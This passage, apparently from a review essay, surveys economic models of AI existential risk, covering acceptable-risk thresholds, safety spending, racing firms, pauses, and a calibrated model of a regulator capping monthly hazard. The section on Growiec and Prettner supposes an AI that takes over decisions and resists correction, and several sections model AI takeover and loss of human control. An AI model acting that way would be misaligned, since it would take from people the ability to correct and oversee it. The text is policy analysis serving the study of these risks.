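Jones then ran 10 million Monte Carlo simulations. He drew the initial risk from between 0 and 2 percent, the share of it that spending could remove from between 0 and 100 percent, and the value of a life from between $5 million and $15 million. He also varied the effectiveness of spending and the length of the period. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in 33.1 percent of them, because the risk was so low, or spending worked so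 badly, that even the first dollar brought less than a dollar of benefit. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8 percent.

In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that he couldn't give an exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now." One percent of American GDP would be more than $310 billion a year.

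### Do the spending figures add up?

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life, which is 120 years of consumption. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. At Jones's value of life, that reduction is worth 0.4 years of consumption. The model treats consumption and GDP as equal before any safety spending, so the two figures are comparable, and the plan costs about four times what it is worth.

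The cause seems to be a mismatch of time units. Jones counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but subtracts the consumption lost in only one of those years. Subtracting all ten years of lost consumption changes the baseline answer to zero, and it stays at zero until the initial risk reaches about 2.4 percent. Most of the Monte Carlo runs would also give zero.

Heavy spending can still be justified after the correction, but only with stronger assumptions. In the corrected model, optimal spending is about 8 percent of GDP a year if the initial risk is 5 percent, the median answer to one version of the question in the AI Impacts survey. It returns to 15.8 percent only if the risk is 10 percent. If the risk is 1 percent but people also care about one future generation, optimal spending is roughly 2.7 percent. Jones's simpler estimate, that removing a 1 percent risk over two decades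 could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year, doesn't have the problem with units, but it is an upper limit because it assumes that the money removes the whole risk.

The assumed link between spending and risk matters at least as much. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk. In Jones's baseline, spending 0.1 percent of GDP a year for ten years (about $31 billion a year in the United States) would lower the risk by only 0.0035 percentage points, a reduction worth less than half its cost. If some cheap and neglected precautions exist, and the same spending would cut the risk from 1 to 0.9 percent, the reduction would be worth 12 times its cost. The exponential curve, which Jones chose for convenience, rules out such high returns unless spending is highly effective throughout.

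The model therefore provides a useful test for safety programmes, but doesn't support a particular budget. A programme is worth funding if the fall in risk, multiplied by about 120, is greater than its cost in years of consumption. Funders can ask anyone who proposes a programme to estimate that fall.

### Extinction that comes later

Both of Jones's papers treat extinction as a single gamble. Growiec and Prettner (2025, revised April 2026) also consider disasters long after AI has taken over the main decisions. An AI might have good goals at first and lose them later, or its goals might stop suiting people as the world changes. If it is also non-corrigible, meaning it resists correction, extinction could follow decades after a successful start.

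They compare each possibility with a world in which AI never takes over and consumption grows at 1.75 percent a year. After a takeover, growth is between 5 and 40 percent. The table shows the most danger their planner would accept in exchange for growth of 30 percent a year, with a discount rate of 3 percent. Their preferred value for risk aversion (θ) is 1.5.

| Threat after an AI takeover | Accepted with γ = 1.5 | Accepted with γ = 1 |
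|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction at a known date | After 196 years or more | After 42 years or more |
| A chance of immediate extinction | 0.28% | 45% |
| A chance of extinction after 50 years, plus a 0.003% chance at once | 1.2% | Any |
| A hazard that rises without limit as consumption grows | Practically none | About 0.9% a year at first |
| A hazard that rises towards a ceiling | Ceiling of 0.009% a year | Ceiling of 1.7% a year |

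The last two rows come from equations in which the hazard m depends on consumption C. They represent side effects of growth that build up unnoticed, such as pollution, new weapons or a loss of human purpose. In the first equation,

m = ε × log C

where ε sets the strength of the effect. Because log C rises by the same amount every year when growth is steady, so does the hazard. With log utility the planner would accept a hazard that starts at about 0.9 percent a year and climbs by 0.03 percentage points annually. The second equation is

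m = M × (1 − exp(−0.00005 × (C − 1)))

which never exceeds the ceiling M. These are the closest thing in this literature to a damage function, but Growiec and Prettner chose both shapes without data, much as climate modellers chose the square of temperature. With the starting consumption that their results imply, the second hazard is already at about 90 percent of its ceiling on the first day, so it hardly rises at all. The equations also leave out any response. A society that noticed the danger could spend more on safety, and the hazard might then fall even as consumption grew.

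A more patient planner tolerates a higher risk of immediate extinction but is less willing to accept certain extinction later. With log utility and 30 percent growth, lowering the discount rate from 5 to 1 percent raises the acceptable chance of immediate extinction from 34 to 69 percent, because more of the benefit lies in the distant, richer future. If extinction is instead certain at some later date, the same change raises the shortest acceptable delay from 30 to 85 years.

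### Where to put the zero

The planner in Growiec and Prettner's model accepts a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction. The planner in Jones's model accepts 4.9 percent, even though Jones assumes slower growth and higher risk aversion, which should both make his planner more cautious. Nearly all of the difference comes from the consumption levels at which they assume life is no better than death.

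Jones chooses that level so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at bare subsistence. Their published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which would put subsistence for an average American at roughly a dollar a year. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption. If they had used Jones's value of six, subsistence would be one-sixteenth of today's consumption and the acceptable risk would be about 16 percent. With γ = 2, their figures make a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption.

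This is a milder form of the problem behind Weitzman's dismal theorem, where the infinity came from futures in which people survive on less and less. Jones's models exclude such futures because people either grow richer or die. Death counts as zero, so extinction removes only the utility of the years that would have followed. In his example with γ = 2, extinction lowers welfare from 325 to 0, so a 1 percent chance of it lowers expected welfare by 3.25. Discounting keeps the total finite even though the future has no end. But the modeller still has to decide how far above zero to value life today, and that choice can change the acceptable risk more than fiftyfold.

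The value of a statistical life is the better way to estimate how much preventing extinction is worth, because it comes from choices people actually make. But those choices involve small risks to individuals. Nobody has bought protection from a 29 percent chance that everyone dies, and people might value that protection quite differently.

The result also depends on whose preferences the modeller uses, since one decision about AI exposes everyone to the same risk. In Jones's model with γ = 2, if an average American values a year of life at six years of consumption, someone who consumes half as much values it at 2.5. At a hazard of 2 percent a year, the average American would never switch the AI on, but the poorer person would run it for more than five years and accept a 10 percent chance of extinction.

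### Is extinction worse than the same number of deaths?

Jones's planner treats a 10 percent chance of human extinction as equal to the death of 10 percent of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying either way. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, because if 90 percent survive, they can have children, rebuild and remember the dead. Jones acknowledges this and says it could justify lower limits. If extinction counted as twice as bad as the same number of separate deaths, his 4.9 percent limit would fall to 2.4 percent.

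Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary reason for distinguishing dangers that strike everyone at once from those that strike individuals. A family can survive the death of one member by having more children, so natural selection should make people more cautious about shared dangers. That might explain why people feel this extra caution, but it doesn't show how much weight a government should give that caution.

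Jones says the hazards in his first model, 1 and 2 percent a year, are "completely made up". His second model avoids this problem by calculating the highest acceptable risk, which readers can compare with any estimate they trust. However, the result of that comparison depends on the model's assumptions. The 5 percent median from the AI Impacts survey is almost the same as the limit for γ = 2 and 10 percent growth. It is too high if γ is 3, and well below the limit if utility is close to logarithmic or AI halves the death rate.

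### What people would pay for certainty

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption people in a prosperous AI-run world would give up, every year forever, to remove the danger. They report results only for log utility, under which people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. With higher risk aversion, the planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up nearly everything.

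Giving up 87.5 percent is less extreme than it sounds, because the economy in this example grows at 30 percent a year. People are left with one-eighth of what they would have had, but growth makes up an eightfold difference in about seven years, so in effect they agree to stay that far behind permanently. People who doubt that AI will bring such growth should expect a much smaller sacrifice to be worthwhile.

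Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They argue that even someone as unworried as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, whose estimate of the danger they put below 0.01 percent, should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption. But their calculation for that case assumes an AI takeover has already happened, then applies a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction followed by a 1 percent chance of extinction after 50 years, or about 2 percent in total. Their own illustration of LeCun's view makes a takeover very unlikely, so the calculation overstates the risk he sees by a factor of about 200.

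They also assume that the payment buys complete safety, whereas real research spending reduces risk by an uncertain amount. A large willingness to pay is a good reason to look hard for ways to reduce the danger, but it does not show that the next billion dollars of research would be well spent.

### Companies instead of a planner

All of these calculations describe what a single planner should choose, but nobody has that role in AI development. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn replace the planner with competing firms. They find a critical market size above which firms race to build AGI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the market is above or below that size.

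Jones told Gilson that he also sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does best by racing, although all would be better off if they all went slower. He suggested a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research, and international controls like those on nuclear weapons. Neither proposal requires knowing exactly how much spending is best.

Jones (2026) suggests in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the gains from AI may arrive more slowly than his earlier examples assume. He argues that production is a chain of tasks held back by its weakest links, so AI has to automate the vast majority of the tasks before growth takes off. But someone with a powerful AI could do great damage by attacking just one link, such as the financial system, so the danger may come well before most of the benefit. In his first model, an AI that adds 10 percent a year to growth is worth switching on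 at any hazard below 1.7 percent a year, but if it adds only 3 percent, the limit is 0.5 percent.

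## When faster technology raises or lowers total risk

Jones's planner decides how long to run an AI that carries a fixed yearly hazard. In other models, the hazard depends on how far technology has advanced, how fast it is advancing, or both, so the speed that minimizes total risk can be faster or slower than today's.

### State hazard and step hazard

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger. A state hazard lasts as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as having large nuclear arsenals, so the total risk grows with time. A step hazard comes from a transition, such as building the first AI system that can outthink people, and doesn't necessarily depend on how long the transition takes. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

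Suppose that society spends T₁ years at the first level of technology, where the hazard is h₁ a year, then takes a step with hazard s₁ to the second level, and so on. The total hazard is

H = (h₁T₁ + h₂T₂ + …) + (s₁ + s₂ + …)

and the probability of catastrophe is again 1 − exp(−H).

For example, suppose three levels have hazards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 percent a year, and society spends ten years at each before reaching lasting safety. The first sum is 1 + 5 + 2, or 8 percent. If the two steps between levels have hazards of 1 and 3 percent, the second sum is 4 percent. Halving the speed doubles the first sum and leaves the second unchanged.

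| Speed | State hazard | Step hazard | Total hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 4% | 4% | 8% | 7.7% |
| Original | 8% | 4% | 12% | 11.3% |
| Half as fast | 16% | 4% | 20% | 18.1% |

People who want to slow down usually expect the extra time to make the steps safer. In this example, safer steps can't offset the delay, because halving the speed adds 8 percentage points to the total hazard and the steps account for only 4. If the steps accounted for 20 points and the extra time halved that, slowing down would reduce the total hazard from 28 to 26 percent.

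Society could also stop forever at the first level, where the hazard is only 0.1 percent a year. The total risk would then take 120 years to reach the 12 percent that society would face by moving on at the original speed. Someone who cares only about the next fifty years should therefore prefer to stop, and someone who cares about the next thousand to move on, even if they agree about every number.

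### Growing out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Much of the mathematics appears in an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). It starts with a world that has only state hazard, where the yearly hazard h depends on the level of technology A. If technology advances at speed v, society spends a time 1/v at each level, and the total is

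H = ∫ (h/v) dA

This is the first of the two sums above, for levels that change continuously. Society passes through every level once, so moving faster lowers the total hazard. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is certain and a temporary burst of speed can't make things worse. Stopping also makes catastrophe certain in the long run, because even a small constant hazard adds up without limit.

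So far, nothing in the model gives a reason to expect the hazard to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe two ways growth could lower it. Growth can bring protective technology sooner, and it can make societies rich enough to pay more for safety.

The 2024 version works out the second of these in detail. A planner could let people consume everything that technology allows, but chooses a share x and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard is

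h = h₀ × A^a × x^b

where b is larger than a, and both are positive. Better technology raises the hazard, and giving up consumption lowers it. Because b is larger than a, a society that froze its consumption and put all further growth into safety would become safer.

As in Jones's models, survival becomes worth more relative to consumption as people get richer. The planner therefore spends nothing on safety at first, and the hazard rises as technology advances. Later, the planner gives up more and more consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

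In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if risk aversion γ is above 1. The hazard then eventually falls each year by

g × (b − a)(γ − 1)/(b + γ − 1)

where g is the growth rate of technology. In the authors' simulation, a = 1, b = 2, γ = 1.5 and g = 2 percent, so the hazard falls by only 0.4 percent a year and takes over 170 years to halve. They set today's hazard at about 0.1 percent a year, and it keeps rising for about 25 years. The chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. If all technology jumped ten years ahead today, that chance would rise by only 0.7 percentage points.

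The fall in risk also requires people to give up a growing share of their potential consumption. With these values, the share they keep eventually falls by 1.2 percent a year, or about 70 percent a century. Consumption still grows by 0.8 percent a year, but nearly everything else goes to safety. Risk would fall as the model predicts only in a society willing and able to spend that much.

### The safest rate of growth

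If each step is equally dangerous at any speed, changing the speed doesn't change the total risk from those steps. But rushing could make steps more dangerous, for instance by leaving less time to notice mistakes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly hazard from new developments rise in proportion to v^ζ, where v is the speed of progress. Faster progress also shortens the time each development takes, so the hazard per unit of progress is proportional to v^(ζ−1). Faster progress therefore lowers this part of the risk if ζ is below 1, raises it if ζ is above 1, and leaves it unchanged if ζ = 1.

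Take ζ = 2 as an example, ignore any response from policy, and count today's speed as 1. If s is the yearly step hazard at today's speed, the total hazard per unit of progress is

h/v + s × v

which is lowest when v = √(h/s).

| State hazard per year (h) | Step hazard per year at today's speed (s) | Safest speed (today = 1) | Hazard per unit of progress, today's speed → safest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
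| 0.1% | 0.025% | 2 | 0.125% → 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.5 | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.1 | 1.01% → 0.2% |

The safest speed is above zero in every row, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue it must be whenever there is any state hazard, but in the last row it is only a tenth of today's speed. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives, takes their paper to mean that slowing down "usually increases the total probability of civilizational failure". A positive safest speed supports that claim only if today's speed is below it.

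A policy response can make faster growth look better. In the 2024 version, once the planner has begun to pay for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + b/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. The limit is this high because the model assumes that safety measures protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works this way, but protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy does not. The paper acknowledges that its equation exaggerates this advantage.

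Their conclusion has become more careful over the years. Aschenbrenner wrote the first version alone. In his model, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology, and the yearly danger is greater in a larger economy. Aschenbrenner (2020) states that faster growth raises risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run, and that even short-term stagnation could do great harm. In the model's worst case, danger grows quickly with the size of the economy, research soon runs into diminishing returns, and catastrophe may be unavoidable.

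A reader called riceissa raised the problem of step hazard in a comment on Aschenbrenner's forum post about the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019). If inventing is like drawing balls from an urn that contains a few deadly ones, as Bostrom has suggested, drawing faster only brings the same danger sooner. Trammell, who had supervised the work, agreed that the model left out experiments that might go wrong. The 2024 version includes them and describes their effect as ambiguous. The 2025 abstract makes a narrower claim than the early drafts, that consumption and survival do not conflict when growth is below the safest rate.

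### Safety that comes with time

All of these results apply when every kind of technology speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a simple example in which protection instead improves with time, regardless of how fast technology advances. Suppose the hazard is proportional to A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time in years, so that better laws and institutions make any given technology safer each year. The total hazard over all time is finite if A grows like (1 + t)^0.5, so humanity may survive, but it is infinite if A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, which makes catastrophe certain.

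AI could resemble this example more than a balanced acceleration, because companies can speed up AI much more easily than governments can speed up legislation. But AI can also help with safety research, so at least some protection will arrive sooner if AI does.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn whether a new technology is safe only as time passes. Each sector of their economy can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows in advance whether this disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely.

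In their example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20 percent. If it is coming, it arrives at a rate of 5 percent a year. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a disaster is still to come falls to 8 percent after 20 quiet years and to 3 percent after 40. A sector should switch when the extra output is worth more than the expected loss, which is proportional to

(probability that a disaster is coming) × (its arrival rate) × (chance of being unable to switch back)

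If the chance of being stuck is 50 percent, this product starts at 0.5 percent a year. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, so the least vulnerable sectors switch first. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

Better technology should therefore spread more slowly in this example, because the damage grows along with the technology. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the present value of permanent damage is the first year's damage divided by 4 percent minus the growth rate. This is 71 times the first year's damage if growth is 2.6 percent, and 500 times if it is 3.8 percent. A short delay gives up little of the technology's value when most of the benefits lie far in the future. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead.

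Private firms adopt new technology too quickly because they ignore part of the harm to others. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector, or a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Their case for slower adoption assumes that the old technology is safe and that society learns just as much whether or not anyone uses the new one. They made the second assumption for simplicity and note that early use might teach people how to use the technology safely.

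Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both by waiting and by using the technology. A regulator oversees a company that may know more than the regulator but cares less about the harm. The policy with the best guaranteed result is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator revises as it learns. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly. A company that stays below the cap probably has bad news or expects to learn something important, so its caution also benefits society.

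The paper doesn't estimate how fast AI should advance. Its main practical lesson is that a regulator can set a sensible limit without knowing everything the company knows. But it models only one company, so it leaves out the possibility that a rival abroad ignores the limit.

### When nobody is in charge

Carl Shulman, in comments that another reader quoted under Aschenbrenner's forum post, objected that modeling a planner who weighs consumption against danger for the whole world is "assuming away approximately all of the problem." Such a planner would never have built nuclear arsenals and would have prepared properly for Covid-19. Real countries bear only part of the harm they cause, and they build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals, which may not change as they get richer.

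In the 2024 paper, escaping a dangerous level of technology sooner reduces state hazard even without any policy. Risk falls even if the planner is very impatient, so the result doesn't depend on unusual concern for future generations. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse this result, but argue that the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth.

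Shulman's objection is still strong. The part of the argument that needs no planner gives no reason to expect a safe future, and it assumes that technologies arrive in a fixed order. Competition can change that order by drawing money into powerful systems and away from protection. The paper itself cites later work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that existing policy on existential risk is far from optimal.

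Two game-theoretic models replace the planner with rival companies. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a fixed speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk remains until safety catches up, even if they pause development.

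Let α be the rate at which full-speed development raises a company's own profit, β the rate at which it lowers its rival's, and k the speed of safety progress as a share of the companies' top speed. If the hazard above the safe level is constant, the companies can't keep to a safe pace when it is below

(1 − k)(α − β)

Racing stops being an equilibrium, meaning that at least one company would gain by changing course, when the hazard is above

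(1 − k)α

Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a company's profit by about 20 percent and cuts its rival's by about 10 percent, and that safety advances at half the top speed. The two limits are then 5 and 10 percent a year. At a hazard of 4 percent a year, the companies race, even though the chance of disaster over 20 years is 55 percent. They count only their own lost profits, and for them the extra growth outweighs the danger. If safety advanced at nine-tenths of the top speed, the limits would fall to 1 and 2 percent. Faster safety research therefore reduces the danger and also makes restraint easier, because companies give up less growth by staying safe.

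Between the two limits, the companies may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Secrecy makes it harder to hold back, because a company can build a lead before its rival finds out. With the same discount rate of 15 percent and hazard of 5.5 percent a year, restraint breaks down if companies can hide new systems for more than about a year. If the hazard is 7.5 percent, restraint breaks down only if they can hide them for more than six years. Outside inspections would matter most when the danger is barely large enough to make companies want restraint.

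In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead consider a pure step hazard, where only further development is dangerous, and assume that a company that stops can't start again. If two companies each see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the hazard of going further is at least as large as the proportional gain in profit. If they find out too slowly, both may keep going until disaster is certain. When companies doubt that their rivals are rational, finding out faster can even backfire, because each may wait for the other to stop first.

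Company leaders have described a similar problem. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Adding competitors may not help. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts them toward speed. Restraint by one side can also be dangerous. In a two-country simulation in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), two kinds of restraint by the leading country raise the probability of a global catastrophe from 80 percent to 87 and 97 percent if the other country keeps racing.

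### How much danger does a pause add?

The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what happens when technology stops, what makes the world safer and who decides.

| Model | Danger if technology stops | What reduces the danger | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Continues | New technology and wealth | One planner | Safest growth rate is positive |
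| Acemoglu and Lensman | None from the old technology | Learning over time | One planner, or separate firms | Adopt slowly at first; firms go too fast |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Depends on the scale already reached | Learning from time and use | A regulator and one company | Cap the speed and revise the cap |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | None | Stopping | Two companies | Both stop if each can see and trust the other |
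| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Continues until safety catches up | Safety progress over time | Two companies | Race or hold back, depending on the hazard |

The first assumption is the easiest to quantify. In the forum discussion, Trammell supposed that the current hazard might be 1 percent a century and guessed that most of it came from existing dangers such as nuclear weapons. In that case, stopping growth might lower the hazard only to 0.8 percent a century. The simulation in the 2024 paper uses a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, roughly ten times Trammell's 1 percent a century.

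Suppose that AI development carries a step hazard of 10 percent, and that every developer agrees to a five-year pause. If the state hazard is 0.8 percent a century, the pause adds 0.04 percentage points of risk, so it lowers total risk if it reduces the later step hazard to below 9.96 percent. If the state hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the pause adds half a percentage point, and the step hazard must fall below 9.5 percent. Either reduction is a modest goal if safety researchers can use the time well, though the calculation leaves out the economic cost of waiting.

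A pause adds much more risk once dangerous systems are in use. If the systems already in use added 1 percentage point of risk a year, the same five-year pause would add 5 points, and it would have to halve the remaining step hazard to avoid raising total risk. Pausing before that point is therefore safer, provided that researchers can learn what they need from weaker systems. If they can learn it only from the dangerous ones, an early pause would give them time they can't use.

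## A calibrated model of compute, safety research and monthly hazard

How much a pause helps depends on how productive safety research is, and Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* centers on that unknown. The model links computing power, capability, safety knowledge, hazard and service to customers, making it one of the most complete AI counterparts of DICE.

In the model, a regulator wants to guarantee two things. The monthly hazard of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, must not exceed a set ceiling. And no capability milestone may arrive more than a year later than it would have at full speed, so that a foreign rival can't take the lead. Slower development leaves more time for safety research, but it uses up the allowed delay.

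### The hazard equation

A lab divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability F runs from 0, when an Automated Coder arrives, to 1, when AI beats the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. The monthly hazard is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × exp(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the state hazard of running a model of capability F for a month. The second is the step hazard, where k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained and the pace is the number of units gained per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards by the same proportion. Adding 0.69 to S halves the total hazard.

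Suppose h is 0.02, k is 0.1 and the pace is 0.2. With no safety knowledge, the hazard is 0.04 a month. Raising safety knowledge, S, to 1.39 halves the hazard twice, to 0.01. If the lab then stops development, only the state hazard remains, which is 0.005 a month.

Safety knowledge grows with the share s of compute that goes to safety research. Relative to its speed at the usual share of 5 percent, learning proceeds at

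0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)

Half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute, since a lab learns just from studying the models it has deployed. The other half depends on dedicated compute, with diminishing returns, so putting all compute into safety, 20 times the usual share, makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

Compute doubles every six months, and better models speed up the research that produces their successors. At full speed the lab therefore covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in that half.

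### The worked example behind the numbers

Most of the model's main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. The group suggested four ways for the US government to slow development. It could order a temporary pause. It could set minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. It could ban companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research. Or it could cap the existential risk that each company may create, as judged by outside assessors, at perhaps 1 percent a month.

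To illustrate the cap, the group supposed that three companies are at the frontier and that the period from the Automated Coder to expert-beating AI takes 18 months at full speed. In that scenario, the chance of an AI takeover would be 75 percent. Requiring companies to make a convincing safety case to the assessors might reduce it to about 40 percent. The group gave these risk figures "for the sake of example". It put the American lead over China at four to eight months, but thought China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because China learns so much from their models.

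The 1 percent figure is an average. A 40 percent chance corresponds to a total hazard of 0.51. Divided among three companies over 18 months, that is 0.95 percent a month for each company, or 0.57 percent if the period lasts 30 months. The group would set the maximum above the average because the early months are less dangerous. Gan's ceiling is a total hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent per company. Gan chose that level because a lab that develops as fast as the ceiling allows uses up exactly its one-year lead.

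### How productive is safety research?

Gan treats the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause, during which safety research continues at its usual share. After the pause, the lab develops at full speed. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386 and a 40 percent chance to 0.511, so the pause has to cut the hazard to 37 percent of its original level. That is a cut of 8.0 percent a month, compounded over 12 months.

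The true figure is slightly higher, because running the starting model for an extra year adds a hazard of 0.018. The full equation is

0.018 + 1.386 × exp(−12 × 0.0861) = 0.511

and a rate of 0.0861 means that each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. No experiment supports this figure. It is the group's guess of 40 percent, converted into a monthly rate.

### When both promises fail

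At full speed, the hazard reaches 1.20 a month by the end, half of it state hazard. By then the lab has done 18 months of ordinary safety research, which has made its models 4.7 times safer. Without that research, the final model's state hazard would be 0.60 × 4.7, or 2.82 a month. At that rate, humanity would have a 6 percent chance of surviving a month.

That is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. Even with all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. The minimum time is

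ln(2.82/0.0492) / (0.0861 × 2.74) = 17.2 months

The deadline allows 30 months, with 18 for development at full speed and 12 for delay. If research is less productive than Gan's fit implies, the minimum rises from 17.2 months in inverse proportion to productivity, and it exceeds 30 months once productivity falls below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value. No rule can then keep both promises, because slowing down, pausing or reordering the work doesn't let the lab produce the knowledge any faster.

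With a ceiling of exactly 1 percent per company, the same formula gives a minimum of 19.3 months and a required productivity of 0.64.

### Learn first, then develop

Passing that test doesn't guarantee success, because the test leaves no compute for capability research. Gan therefore constructs a policy, called learn-then-replay, that includes both safety and capability research. For a year the lab puts all its compute into safety research while capability stands still. It then follows the full-speed development path exactly 12 months late. Compute has quadrupled in the meantime, so capability research that would have taken half of the lab's compute now takes an eighth, and the rest goes to safety.

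The policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. This threshold is higher than 0.57 mainly because the last steps of development also carry step hazard, and offsetting it takes one more halving. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can neither offer a policy that works nor rule one out. The chance of catastrophe under learn-then-replay is 8 percent at 0.69 of the fitted productivity and 2 percent at the fitted value.

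Customers receive nothing for 30 months, so they lose all of the value of the first two years' service but only 13 percent of the value of the first five years, because AI is much better and more plentiful by the later years. If the regulator is sure that research is at least as productive as the fit implies, a milder version is enough to keep the chance of catastrophe at 8 percent. The lab learns for 7.5 months and then gives 39 percent of its compute to customers, who lose 52 percent of two-year value and 4 percent of five-year value.

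Compute grows 32-fold over the 30 months under every rule. By the end, capability research alone uses four times as much compute as the whole lab had at the start. In the strict version the lab has no customers, so investors or the government would have to pay for the chips. Without that funding, the lab would fall behind the full-speed path and miss the deadline.

### Reruns with other inputs

Gan reruns the model with a full-speed period of 36 months instead of 18. The required productivity falls from 0.57 to 0.50, and learn-then-replay needs 0.59. The lab now does twice as much ordinary safety research along the way, but Gan keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent, so the final model has to be more dangerous, with an unprotected state hazard of 9.1 a month. Customers now lose 43 percent of five-year value under learn-then-replay, because they wait 48 of the 60 months.

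The other reruns lower the full-speed risk to 25, 10 and 5 percent, closer to what surveys of AI researchers have found. The required productivity necessarily stays at 0.57 each time, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk and the final hazard is therefore always 57 times the ceiling. The last two columns apply Gan's formula to a ceiling held at its original level, as it would be if a government had already written it into law.

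| Full-speed risk | Gan's ceiling, per month | Productivity needed | Minimum learning time if the ceiling stays at 0.0492 | Productivity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0492 | 0.57 | 17.2 months | 0.57 |
| 25% | 0.0102 | 0.57 | 10.5 months | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.0037 | 0.57 | 6.2 months | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.0018 | 0.57 | 3.2 months | 0.11 |

In the last row, a lab going at full speed with ordinary safety research would never reach the fixed ceiling. The total risk therefore matters a great deal when choosing a cap, and these reruns don't resolve the dispute over it.

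### Algebra and inputs

Whatever the calibration, no regulator can guarantee to keep hazard under a ceiling and also meet a deadline if the ceiling is below the final model's unprotected state hazard and safety research might be arbitrarily weak. Evidence about the productivity of safety research is therefore worth having regardless of the other numbers.

The equations also imply that research productivity matters more than the danger of the final model. If that model were ten times as dangerous, the minimum learning time would rise by 9.8 months, from 17.2 to 27. If research were half as productive, the minimum time would double to 34.4 months. This is because the hazard falls exponentially, with each month of work removing the same fraction of what remains.

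But the exponential is an assumption, like the squared temperature in DICE. Safety researchers may solve the easy problems first, so that each halving takes longer than the one before. If each took a quarter longer, 5.8 halvings would take nearly 32 months, and both promises would fail even at the fitted productivity. Research might also be unable to remove some of the danger, as in Jones's spending model, where money can remove only part of the risk.

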